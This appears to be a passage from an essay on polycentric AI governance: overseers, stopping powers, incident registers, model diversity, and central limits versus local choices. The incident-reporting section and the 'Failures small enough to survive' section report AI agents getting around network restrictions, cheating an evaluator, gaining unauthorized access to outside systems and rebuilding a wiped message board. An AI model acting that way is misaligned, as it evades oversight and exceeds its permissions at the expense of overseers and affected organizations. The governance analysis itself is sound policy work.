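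The table sets out the evidence on Ostrom's four preconditions, along with observation and independence, which learning also requires.

| Condition | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Several developers compete, and customers can download models that trail the leaders by months | Nvidia supplies over 60% of computing power; Amazon and Google invest in, supply and compete with Anthropic |
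| Courts | States are suing OpenAI, and a judge blocked a federal designation of Anthropic | Export controls escape ordinary review; Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party |
| Constitution | California and the European Union publish rules that developers can read in advance | The US release framework is secret, and no enforceable rule on advanced AI binds both Washington and Beijing |
| Party competition | American and European voters can replace their governments, and rival donors back different AI policies | China has one-party rule; AI companies and their investors can outspend most other people |
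| Observation | Outside assessors publish reports, and METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public | Access depends on consent, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence |
| Independence | Luna and Sol disagreed in about a third of decisions about exploitation | On one set of tests, pairs of models that both erred gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time |

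## What polycentric governance would require when a few AI actors dominate

The number of AI companies is a poor way to judge whether anyone can correct the strongest of them. Three developers that answer to several courts, regulators and customers may be easier to correct than twenty that all answer to one official. Evidence from cities, water basins and fisheries suggests six requirements for governing a few powerful developers, and a real arrangement could fail any of them.

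### Leaving one developer and starting another

Exit is usable if an organization can leave the strongest developer without endangering its own work. A hospital that schedules operations with one company's model could test this by switching to another company's model for a week each year. Entry is usable if a newcomer can get computing power from a supplier that does not compete with it.

Publicly funded computing makes it easier for new AI providers to enter the market, which gives customers more choice. The United States has set up a National AI Research Resource for this purpose, and Europe has a supercomputing program called EuroHPC. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) treats both as steps toward an AI commons, in which the people who produce and depend on a resource make its rules, as the fishers Elinor Ostrom studied did. The BigScience collaboration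 has already used publicly granted supercomputer time to produce an openly licensed language model.

No public pool of computing power comes close to what the leading companies have, and Garrido-Merchán counts this bottleneck among the main limits of the idea. But customers can switch to a newcomer once its model is good enough for their own work, even if it doesn't match the leader's. Most schools and courts can probably manage without the best model. A ministry defending its networks against hackers may not be able to, so it needs other protections.

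### More than one body with the power to stop

At least two bodies, with separate budgets and separately appointed leaders, should be able to stop or penalize the strongest developer without each other's consent. They should also have used this power or rehearsed it in front of outsiders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that authority to stop something is unproven until it has been tested.

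One proposal would put a team of supervisors inside each leading developer. All the developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so no company could punish its supervisors by cutting their pay. A supervisor would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and then to the independent body, with a deadline at each stage. Someone who did not report to the chief executive could then stop the company from starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment.

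Developers could create these powers by contract before any legislature acted. As a precedent, Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the New York clearing house, an association of banks that, before the United States had a central bank, examined its members and could expel them.

Supervisors often hesitate to use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. In 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. A second body, such as a public regulator, could act when the first one hesitates. But when more bodies can refuse a model, a good model is more likely to be wrongly refused. A halt ordered by one body could therefore expire after 30 days unless a court or another regulator extended it.

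### Rules the developer cannot waive

A rule binds the strongest developer only if the developer cannot change it and officials who want the developer's help cannot quietly excuse a breach. For example, Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

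Regulators need staff to use these powers. The evaluation unit at the EU's AI Office had 36 people just before it gained the power to demand access to models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office still sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Outside experts can help, but some depend on developers for access or future work. A mandatory fee on all large developers would let the office train its own staff.

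### Failures that others can learn from

Developers should have to report a serious failure to outsiders within days, with enough detail for other developers to look for the same fault. OpenAI did not meet this standard in its handling of the Hugging Face break-in. The company's agents had also gotten around network restrictions and cheated an evaluator. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

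After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure had led a rival to discover its own failures, which is the kind of learning the Ostroms hoped for, but this depended on OpenAI's decision to publish. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the EU's new powers, quotes a member of the European Parliament who complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

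Several regulators could share an incident register that recorded when staff first saw a warning sign and when someone properly assessed it. At OpenAI, the gap was about two months. Companies might respond by looking less carefully, because they cannot report warning signs they never notice. Regulators could reduce this problem by penalizing concealment much more heavily than a reported mistake, and by protecting employees who come forward, for whom the EU has opened a confidential channel. A full report could also show criminals how to repeat an attack, so regulators could keep the technical details confidential and publish a summary.

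### Different models, data and values

Several centers of decision help most when they rarely make the same mistakes and do not all apply the same values to contested questions. Public bodies could encourage these differences through the AI models they buy. For example, before adopting a model to review a benefits agency's decisions, a tribunal could test it and the agency's model on old cases, and reject it if it repeated most of the errors made by the agency's model.

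Values are harder to test because the old cases have no agreed answers. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) expect people to go on disagreeing about values however long they talk, so they want communities to shape the AI they use instead of leaving developers to find one correct set of values. A comedy writer's assistant, for example, can risk a joke that a technical support assistant should not make. Leibo and most of his co-authors work at Google DeepMind but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

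Leibo and colleagues suggest that one company could supply a general model and maintain its basic safety limits while others adapted it to particular settings. This might produce only shallow variety. If a hundred communities adapt the same model, its developer can still change the next version for all of them, and many of its factual errors will probably survive the adaptation. Communities would have more protection if they could choose between at least two general models from independent developers. Leibo and colleagues have reason to want this too, since they warn against letting any one patch of the quilt dominate the rest.

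### Failures small enough to survive

Courts, hospitals and rival developers should be able to keep working if the leading model disappears or turns out to be badly wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register of AI agents, which is one way to limit the damage. Each agent would have a named owner, a written purpose, only the permissions it needs, and a date when it stops unless someone renews it. They cite a survey in which 82 percent of organizations found unapproved agents running, but treat the figure as rough because a seller of control tools commissioned the survey.

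An expiry date cannot stop an agent that evades it. After OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. A register is also no use once a developer has published a model that can help people make a contagious virus, because nobody could recall the copies. The best reason for some central limits is that such failures have to be prevented.

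### Can a few developers be enough?

Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance in a given year of trying to release a dangerous model. Any one of three overseers can block a release, and each has a 60 percent chance of recognizing the danger. If they err independently, all three miss it 6.4 percent of the time (0.4³). The table shows the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through during the year.

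| Oversight | Two developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Three overseers that err independently | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| Three overseers that always make the same mistakes | 7.8% | 33.5% |
| One captured authority that blocks nothing | 19.0% | 65.1% |

With these invented figures, two developers under a captured authority pose about three times the risk of ten under independent overseers. In every row, risk also rises with the number of developers, as it did with the number of fishery authorities in the crab case.

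The table leaves out the variety and choice that rival developers provide. Rivals also make it easier to punish the leading developer. If there are only two developers, blocking one leaves a monopoly, and a government that depends on AI for its own work will hesitate to do that. With three or four, the government can block one and still choose among suppliers.

Polycentric governance could work with only a few developers if courts, legislatures, evaluators and users were independent of them. Overseers would need their own money and expertise, and public services could not depend on any one company.

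Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, raises a serious difficulty for this answer. He considers a hypothetical superintelligent AI with limited authority to govern. Separate checks on a governing body usually work because the people who run them can roughly understand what it is doing. If the AI were far more capable than all those people, the checks would weaken together, since they all depend on the same human ability to oversee it.

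A developer with far better private models than anyone else could cause a similar problem. If three overseers all needed the developer's own model to interpret the evidence, they might make the same mistakes, as in the second row of the table. An independent model of similar ability would help them check what the developer told them, so one rival close behind the leader would help more than twenty far behind.

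Many developers under one captured authority would offer much less protection than their number suggests. Suppose a licensing office can close any of fifty companies and privately tells each to play down a government scandal. The office would resemble Vincent Ostrom's party boss. A customer who switches companies will get the same answer, and may even take the agreement among fifty models as confirmation.

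*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) assigns testing to developers, local monitoring to the organizations that use AI, enforcement to regulators and courts, and criticism to the public. This division is sensible, but more than one body needs the power to enforce. If one regulator holds all of that power, whoever captures the regulator can ignore what the other overseers discover.

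### The case for distributed governance

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) favor a network of governments, standards bodies, companies and experts over a single global authority for AI, which they consider premature. They argue that some duplication in the network creates natural experiments and that no single failure stops everything. In 2023, for example, the G7 group of wealthy democracies adopted a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. A wider group of 49 governments then formed to support it, and the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organization, developed a way for companies to report whether they were following it.

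This shows that a network can spread a policy quickly, but a voluntary code cannot stop an unwilling developer. Many of the bodies in the network can only advise, so it contains fewer centers of decision than its size suggests. Kerry and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may exploit differences between national rules and governments may compete to have the weakest rules. Their two research institutes, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies, receive money from large technology companies but say the money does not influence their findings.

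The paper's comparison with the internet is useful partly because of what went wrong. The internet works without a central governing body, but according to the paper, engineers had to add much of its security and privacy later. Engineers can repair an insecure network while people are using it, but they could not do the same for a dangerous model that thousands of people had already copied.

Distributed governance is more convincing for local rules. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes a study of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The bodies had similar aims but different methods. To make AI decisions accountable, ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov argues that governments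 could cooperate by recognizing each other's rules when different rules achieve the same result. But policy documents mostly show what governments intend, so a government should check whether people can challenge a wrong decision under a foreign rule before recognizing it.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also favor a polycentric design. They would treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses, and extend constitutional checks and balances to all four. This draws attention to decisions that no human reviews. But a developer that can retrain a system or switch it off still has final control over it, so counting the two as separate centers would make power look more dispersed than it is. The proposal also assumes a liberal democracy.

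### The case for central authority

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in trade, environmental and other treaties. Separate bodies can work against each other. From 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that became a serious problem for climate treaties. Governments took almost thirty years to agree on an amendment to address this. A central body could also save poorer countries and civil society groups the expense of attending dozens of meetings.

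Central bodies are slow to create, however. Governments negotiated the Kyoto climate agreement for three years and waited another eight for it to take effect. Strict rules may also drive away the powerful states a central body most needs. Cihon and colleagues found that either a central body or a fragmented system could be more prone to capture. Lobbyists may find one body cheaper to influence than many, but with many bodies, a rich company can send people to every meeting while its smaller opponents cannot. They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation, and that a central body might cover only certain dangerous uses or large-scale computing.

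The argument about racing has grown stronger since then. In September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders of the largest AI developers said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that paused might fall behind its rivals without making the world safer. Countries face the same problem. Local experiments cannot solve it, because each developer's best choice depends on what the others do at the same time.

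Racing among AI developers is a reason to have a common rule, but no single authority has to set it. Developers can agree by contract to pause, and governments can enforce similar laws in their own territories. Both methods leave gaps because a contract does not bind companies that refuse to sign, and a law may not reach developers abroad. Even so, a central body that could set every rule for AI would have far more power than it needed to stop a race.

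### Central limits and local choices

A mixed design would make a central authority responsible for a short list of limits on irreversible harms and leave other decisions to overlapping authorities.

| Decision | Who would decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model that greatly helps people make biological weapons | Central limit; any participating regulator can block | Nobody can recall the copies |
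| Letting agents able to copy themselves operate on the open internet | Central limit; any participating regulator can block | They may spread before anyone can stop them |
| Using AI tutors in schools | School boards, under national laws on rights | Boards can compare results and change course |
| Setting how a chatbot discusses religion | Users and communities, within the law | People will continue to disagree |
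| Using AI to refuse a welfare claim | The agency, subject to appeal in court | The claimant needs someone else to turn to |

Aviation regulators share standards but can still act alone. A United Nations agency sets common standards, and national authorities apply them. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, describes air safety as one of the most strictly enforced and best harmonized systems of regulation. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to one of its failures, the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator had let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

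A government could also abuse its blocking power by using a safety limit to hold back a foreign competitor. It should therefore have to publish its reasons, apply the same test to its own companies and accept review by an independent court.

### Who decides what is central

Whoever classifies a decision as one to be made centrally gains power over it. Many cases can be settled by asking whether anyone can undo the harm and whether the place that allows it can keep it within its borders. No one can undo or contain the harm from publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons, but a school district can usually do both with the harm from a poor AI tutor.

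Political persuasion is harder to classify. A chatbot might change election results in several countries, and the effects could not be undone. But a central office that controlled what chatbots say about politics could protect its own allies, and voters might then be unable to vote them out. Some serious and irreversible harms should therefore stay off the central list, because the power to prevent them would be even more dangerous.

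The central authority should not write its own list. Legislatures could approve each item. In an emergency the authority could add one itself, but the addition would lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the legislatures renewed it. Judges whom the authority did not appoint could hear complaints that it had exceeded its powers or failed to use them.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a central warning system for AI risks, suggests other safeguards. Cooling-off periods would make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry, and panels drawn from different groups would make the office harder for leading companies to capture. To prevent abuse by the state, the plan would limit what information the office could collect and what it could use that information for. It would also add an oversight board and sunset clauses, which end a power unless lawmakers renew it.

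Sunset clauses also carry a risk, because a developer might wait for a ban on a dangerous release to expire. It would be safer to let emergency powers lapse automatically but require a vote to remove an established limit. The higher authority would still face constant pressure to expand, especially if it became more competent than local governments. Rost expects that pressure to be greatest when the authority is a superintelligent AI, because it could claim to do every job better.

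These safeguards depend on a court that everyone obeys. The United States and China have no such court, so each would have to verify the other's compliance with any agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. Inspectors could probably find a large computing center too, but they would have much more trouble finding a copied model, which fits on a few storage drives. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce on large training runs than on models that already exist.
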